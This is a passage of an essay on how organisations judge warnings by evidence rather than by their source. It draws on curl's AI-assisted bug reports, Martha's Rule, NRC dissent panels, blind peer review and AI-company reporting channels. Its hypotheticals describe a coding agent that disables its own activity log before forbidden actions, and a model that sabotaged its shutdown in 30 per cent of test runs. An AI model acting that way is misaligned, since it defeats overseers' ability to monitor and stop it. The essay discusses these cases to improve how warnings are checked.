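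In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. Stenberg began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and immediately banned anyone who submitted what his team judged to be AI slop. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were slop and only about 5 per cent had identified a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. At those rates, the team spent at least 30 person-hours reviewing reports for each genuine vulnerability.

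Suspicion of AI-written reports was well founded at that point, but if curl had refused to read them, it would soon have missed real problems. On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for flaws, reported a real vulnerability. The next month a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI-powered code analyser. Stenberg (2025) recounts in *A new breed of analyzers* that these led to about 50 fixes and that few were completely mistaken. Curl was still receiving slop at the time, and he concluded that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

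The category "AI-written" was too broad because it covered both someone pasting a chatbot's guess into a form and a specialist using a purpose-built tool. Judging people by rank or nationality can cause the same problem.

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith. By April the slop had almost vanished. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all were made with AI, but 15 to 16 per cent identified real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the slop began.

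AI improved and the cash reward was removed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this improvement. Removing the reward can't explain all of it. That might deter people who invent flaws, but it wouldn't help anyone find real ones, and the number of real ones found also rose.

By October every recent report to curl had involved AI to some extent, so AI involvement couldn't help separate good reports from bad ones and had a likelihood ratio of 1. Some of curl's users still told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI, mostly because they objected to the technology. In *ignore the slop* (2026) he replied that refusing to fix real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would leave users exposed. An ethical objection to AI may be a good reason not to use it, but it doesn't affect whether a flaw found with AI exists.

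Polish had also stopped being a useful sign. Writing a polished technical report used to take a person time and some understanding, so polish was weak evidence that the reporter had found something. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe slop as confident and overly polite but without substance. Once a chatbot could write a polished report about any imaginary flaw, polish became nearly as common in bad reports as in good ones. But AI made another kind of evidence easier to produce. Many reports now come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Maintainers can run it and see what happens, regardless of who or what wrote the report.

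Being able to reproduce a fault doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was right 11 per cent of the time if only confirmed vulnerabilities count, but 41 of its 45 findings identified real faults. The project had also recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, so the 11 per cent is not directly comparable with April's figure.

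The curl case also shows a limit of the rule that a warning is worth checking whenever the expected loss is larger than the cost of the check. A vulnerability in billions of devices could do so much damage that almost any report would pass this test, but the maintainers have limited time to read reports. Stenberg's slides quote a security company's example in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would have cost $128,000 in staff time to review. When warnings are that cheap to produce, time spent on one is taken from the others. A source's record is then useful for deciding which to read first, even where it would be a poor reason to discard one.

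In October, curl began asking people to report low and medium severity issues publicly, so that volunteers could help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, all labelled low severity. His team postponed them until after a release due four days later. The delay was a reasonable risk, since nothing in the first batch had turned out worse than low severity.

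## How can AI companies and safety researchers judge a warning on its evidence?

Curl's maintainers improvised their rules as reports came in. Hospitals, a nuclear regulator and academic conferences have had longer to design ways to examine a claim without relying too much on who made it. English hospitals now let almost anyone demand a second review of a patient, the regulator offers dissenting staff a panel review and a written answer, and many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers.

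### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bicycle in 2021 and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital, and staff did not respond to her family's worries that she was getting worse. She died, and a coroner ruled the next year that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for a way for families to bypass the doctors in charge, and English hospitals began introducing one in 2024.

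Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are failing to respond to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review without first persuading the ward's doctors. Patients, relatives and carers can do the same by ringing a number the hospital advertises.

People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in the last month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives detailed results up to March 2026. The table shows how often the reviewers found acute deterioration.

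| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Reviewers confirmed staff calls twice as often as family calls. A hospital with two calls waiting and one free reviewer could reasonably answer the staff call first. But a hospital that ignored families because most of their calls were about something else would have missed almost two-thirds of the cases. Part of the gap may also come from reviewers discounting family calls, because they knew who had called.

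Fewer patients went to intensive care than the publicity suggests. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), which covers the period to February, officials reported 524 "potentially life-saving interventions". By March the same category had reached 574, but only 200 of those were transfers to intensive-care or high-dependency units. Another 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to a specialist ward, and 78 were labelled "other". A further 1,930 calls led to other changes in treatment, such as new drugs or a scan. In 1,832 cases the reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating but gave only advice.

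Hospitals already had an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026, and 81 per cent of those scores were too low to trigger a review. Reviewers still moved the patient or changed the treatment in 1,248 of the low-scoring cases. When testers told OpenAI that GPT-4o felt slightly off, the model's metrics looked good, and nobody was obliged to carry out a similar review.

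These figures do not show how many patients would have died without a call, because ward staff might have noticed an hour later that some of them were getting worse. A three-year national evaluation began in July 2026. NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* says the researchers will also look at workload, value for money and whether the scheme reaches people who struggle to be heard.

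Martha's Rule may not be reaching them now. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32 per cent had heard of it, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know of it as others. An interim evaluation of three hospital sites found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have trouble with the language. It also found that hospitals needed to do better at telling callers what staff had done.

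The opposite problem is that people call the number about other things. An anonymous critical-care nurse wrote in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) that wider awareness had brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse's hospital had run a similar line for six years and received five to ten calls a month for most of that time. The burden still looks light nationally, at about one call per thousand admissions. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. Every trust's NHS contract now requires it to run the scheme, according to Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha’s Rule* (2026).

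### Differing professional opinions

A reviewer can settle many of these calls by examining the patient. Technical disputes usually take longer, and the person raising them may be contradicting a decision managers have already made. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for such disputes called the Differing Professional Opinion.

Under the NRC directive (2023), staff should first talk to their supervisor. If that fails, an employee or contractor can submit a written objection to an established position. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews it and makes recommendations to a senior manager, usually the head of the office or region handling the case. That manager must give the objector a decision with reasons and set dates for any follow-up. The goal is to finish within 135 business days. The objector can then appeal to the agency's executive director or, in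 some cases, to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) adds in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the panel has three members, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by asking a manager to present the case.

Panels sometimes find against their own agency. In 2017 NRC inspectors reported five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and an NRC staff member objected that the plant had broken no rule. The panel agreed with the objection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. Another panel upheld an objection that the NRC had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. The process therefore doesn't simply favour whoever is more alarmed.

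Few people use the objection process. In its review, the NRC (2014) counted 28 cases since 2004 and 24 decisions. In a survey of all staff, 15 per cent said they would be unwilling to file an objection, 18 per cent worried that filing one could hurt their careers, and 46 per cent were unsure whether it would.

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reason to worry about filing formal objections. Government Executive (2014) reported a survey of people who had filed them. Three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the agency's inspector general had substantiated several of the complaints about performance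 reviews.

Later figures for the Differing Professional Opinion process look worse but are weaker evidence. Utility Dive reported that all the responses to a 2016 survey of people who had used the process described exclusion from work and missed promotions. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* warns that "all" might mean one person. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, so it was questioning evidence that supported its own case. It put more weight on a 2015 survey of the whole agency, in which 68 per cent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

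The process is also slow. A case that used all the time allowed for the decision and appeal would take about ten months, long enough for an AI company to release several models. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, has recommended quicker reviews, ways to settle disputes without escalating them, and more effort on the objections that matter most for safety. Focusing on those objections would help a company that received hundreds, but someone would have to judge which ones matter before anyone had examined them.

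Another weakness is that the manager who decides may run the office that the objector is criticising. The appeal and the written reasons partly remedy this. Outsiders can also ask for written records. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman to request the formal objections that staff had filed under a related process.

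### Hiding the author's name

At the NRC, objectors can ask for a surrogate to hide their identity. Under double-blind peer review, reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. The experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed how much one famous author can sway reviewers of one paper. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested the effect of names across a whole conference in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017).

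The conference, on web search and data mining, received 500 papers. Each went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. Compared with the blind reviewers, those who could see the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times the odds for one from a top university and 2.10 times the odds for one from a top company. If a blind reviewer had a 30 per cent chance of recommending a paper from a top company, a reviewer who could see the names would have a chance of about 47 per cent.

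Reviewers who could see authors' names also bid to review 22 per cent fewer papers, and preferred those from well-known institutions. A warning can likewise go unread when a busy manager scans a list of senders and opens only the messages from those who look important.

The experiment did not swap names on the same paper, so the researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to control for quality. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh pointed out in 2019 that this method can make reviewers look biased when they are not. If famous authors write better papers, and two blind scores measure quality only roughly, names will seem to matter even to a fair reviewer. The true effect may be smaller than the published one.

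Blinding also has drawbacks. A reviewer who does not know who wrote a report cannot tell whether the writer stands to profit from it, has been right before, or saw the failure firsthand. The reviewer also cannot ask the writer questions directly. Hiding the name often works reasonably well at large conferences. Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported in 2018 that between 74 and 90 per cent of reviews at three software conferences contained no correct guess at an author. But in a team of twelve where only one person works on the part the report covers, everyone will know who wrote it.

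A company can avoid some of this by hiding the source only until the reviewer has judged the evidence and written the judgement down.

### Channels for concerns at AI companies

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent from channels that must resolve it. With the first kind, leaders learn that somebody disagrees but have little obligation to respond. The second kind requires someone to work through the disagreement, and is more common at agencies where the disputes are technical. She recommends the second kind, modelled on the NRC's, for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI. Her distinction is just as useful for assessing the channels companies have now.

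AI companies say little in public about how they judge warnings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. For risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and most did not mention a senior executive in charge of risk.

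Those scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The missing roles still matter to someone with a warning. In Winnipeg, nobody seemed to know who the surgeon reported to, and the nurses had no obvious place to take their complaints.

Whistleblowing rules are even harder to compare, because OpenAI was the only company graded in the July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that had published its full policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index and campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI published it after news reports about exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them and investigate. That obliges someone to examine the content of a warning, but only if the danger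 also involves a breach of the policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees don't have to prove their report, but they need reasonable cause to believe it, and they may take it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to investigate.

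Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken, and at least once a quarter they must tell their officers and directors about reports. These rules make it harder for a warning to get lost in someone's inbox, but they don't require an independent panel, reasons for rejecting the claim, or an appeal.

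The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers a safety engineer but not a contractor who labels data and notices something alarming. An employee in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Contractors do better in the European Union, whose whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Organisations with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive defines follow-up as action to assess whether the allegations are accurate, so someone must examine the report's content. But the directive covers breaches of law, so it may not help an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous in a way that no rule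 yet forbids.

### Outside assessors

An assessor from another organisation has less to fear from the company's managers than an employee does. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. It compared these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

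OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms protect the speaker fairly well, since neither company can simply suppress a finding it dislikes. They also give people with technical skill close access to the evidence. But a company can let an assessor publish a finding and still not act on it. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has released it. The assessors also depend on the companies for access, which might make them less critical.

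An employee with a concern might take it to one of these assessors, but the published terms don't give the assessors the job of hearing appeals. Either company could easily change that by letting staff send the assessors disputed reports and promising to respond in writing to their conclusions.

### Language models that sort reports

Companies that receive thousands of reports may ask a language model to read them first. The model can still discount a report because of its source, even though it has no career to protect and doesn't get tired. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich tested four models in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025). The models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, then rated how far they agreed with each one. Sometimes the researchers gave no author, and at other times they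 said that another AI model or a person of a particular nationality had written the statement.

The four models agreed closely with one another when no author was given. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, the models' ratings fell, and DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell especially far, although it is a Chinese model. Because only the attribution had changed, the drop is an example of source discount.

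The models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, and the statements were opinions, not reports of faults, so a newer model reading a crash log may behave quite differently. A company can run the counterfactual test on its own system by submitting the same report a hundred times as a senior engineer's and a hundred times as a contractor's, then comparing the scores. This wouldn't work with a human manager, who would remember the report. The simplest precaution is to remove the name before the model reads anything. The model could still find clues to the author in spelling or unusual phrasing, so the company should also test it on rewritten copies.

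### One warning, step by step

Suppose an AI company is ten working days from releasing a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself. A contractor who reads transcripts for the company posts a furious message calling the managers reckless liars. She writes that the agent switches off its own activity log before doing things it has been told not to do. She saw this in 3 of the 40 transcripts she read, and she attaches all three. She has also written online that the company should not exist.

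Her rank, tone and cultural position all count against her, so the first step is to separate them from the evidence. Someone outside the agent's team writes a summary that gives the claim, the three transcripts, how many transcripts she read and how she came to read them. The summary leaves out her name, job and insults. She then checks it, because a polite rewrite can turn her warning into a very different one, such as "the log is sometimes incomplete."

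Two engineers who did not build the agent assess the summary separately. They check the transcripts against the company's own records and confirm that she did not invent them. Past reviews suggest that about 1 agent in 20 has had a fault this serious at the same stage, which gives odds of 1 to 19. Allowing for the chance that the log crashed for an unrelated reason, both engineers judge that the evidence is six times as likely if the agent is evading its log as it would be otherwise. They multiply the odds by six and record the result, 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 per cent.

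They learn who sent the report only at this point. Most of what they learn is irrelevant, including her opinion of the company, because the records are the company's own. But they can now ask how she chose the 40 transcripts, and she can't remember whether she picked ones that looked odd. Selected cases are weaker evidence than random ones, so it is fair for them to lower the likelihood ratio from 6 to 4, which reduces the probability to 17 per cent. They have to record the reason for the change, and "she is a contractor" would not be enough.

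The company set its thresholds months earlier by weighing the effort of a check against the loss it might prevent. Any report above 2 per cent gets two days of an engineer's time, and any report above 20 per cent stops the release at once. Both figures are high enough for a check, but only the blind figure would have stopped the release, so the company can see exactly what its view of the source changed. With ten days left before the release, using the adjusted figure does little harm. If the release were the next morning, as the Challenger launch was, it would be safer to use the higher figure until someone had done the check.

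Before looking, the engineers agree that four or more cases in 400 randomly drawn transcripts would change the plan. They find six, so the company delays the release while the team repairs the agent.

The contractor was right about the danger, but she had overstated how common it was. The agent evaded its log in 1.5 per cent of the random transcripts, compared with 7.5 per cent of hers. If 1.5 per cent is the true rate, a random batch of 40 transcripts would contain three or more cases only about one time in 45, so she had probably picked out suspicious ones. A manager could fairly have said she exaggerated, but dismissing her warning for that reason would have meant releasing a faulty agent.

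She gets a written reply that gives both figures, explains what the company will do and by when, and names someone outside the engineers' chain of command to whom she can appeal. The reply would matter even more if the check had found no problem, because silence might discourage the next contractor from giving a warning.

Finally, the company records the engineers' estimates from before and after they learned the source, along with the outcome. After a hundred reports, it can see whether knowing the source made the estimates more accurate. If contractors' warnings proved correct about as often as the blind estimates predicted, the engineers had no good reason to lower their estimates after learning the source. The company should also check a random sample of the reports that fell below the threshold, because otherwise it will find out about false alarms but almost never about dangers it missed.

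The numbers in such a procedure are partly guesses. Engineers who want the release to go ahead can guess low, and the person who writes the summary can leave out an important detail. Writing each step down makes these problems easier to catch later but does not prevent them. The steps were each tried separately, in different places, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work together. A company that received 3,000 reports a week could not follow the whole procedure for each one, and would have to reserve it for claims that might stop a release.

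### Critics whom safety researchers dislike

Safety researchers also receive warnings, some from people they find hard to listen to. Suppose an investor who calls them a doomsday cult attacks one of their best-known results, a test in which a model sabotaged its own shutdown in 30 per cent of runs. He claims the model did this only because its instructions told it to finish its task at all costs.

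The researchers can separate the insult from the claim here too. A colleague could summarise the claim without naming the investor, and someone who didn't design the test could rerun it without that sentence. If sabotage fell to 2 per cent, the investor was right about the test, and the researchers should correct the paper. That result would not show that the field is a cult, or that 2 per cent is nothing to worry about. If sabotage stayed near 30 per cent, the researchers could answer him with a result that any reader could check.

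Before deciding how much effort to put into checking an objection, researchers can ask what they would have done if a friend in the next office had sent it. They can ask the same question about findings that support their own side. A frightening result from a respected colleague should be rerun too, because people who expect a result are slow to look for mistakes in it.

The same applies to critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Suppose one of them reports that a model's safety filter refuses medical questions more often when people write in a regional dialect. The laboratory can send the filter the same questions in the dialect and in the standard language and count the refusals, without first settling whether she is right about extinction.

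Some criticisms are about the researchers themselves, such as the accusation that they serve the companies that fund them. Hiding the researchers' identities doesn't help here, because the criticism is about who they are. The useful evidence is who pays for the work and whether the researchers have published findings that hurt their funders. Other disputes, such as whether AI will ever escape human control, are too broad for an engineer to settle with a two-day check of 400 transcripts. Each side can still make dated predictions about the next year or two and keep a record of who was right.
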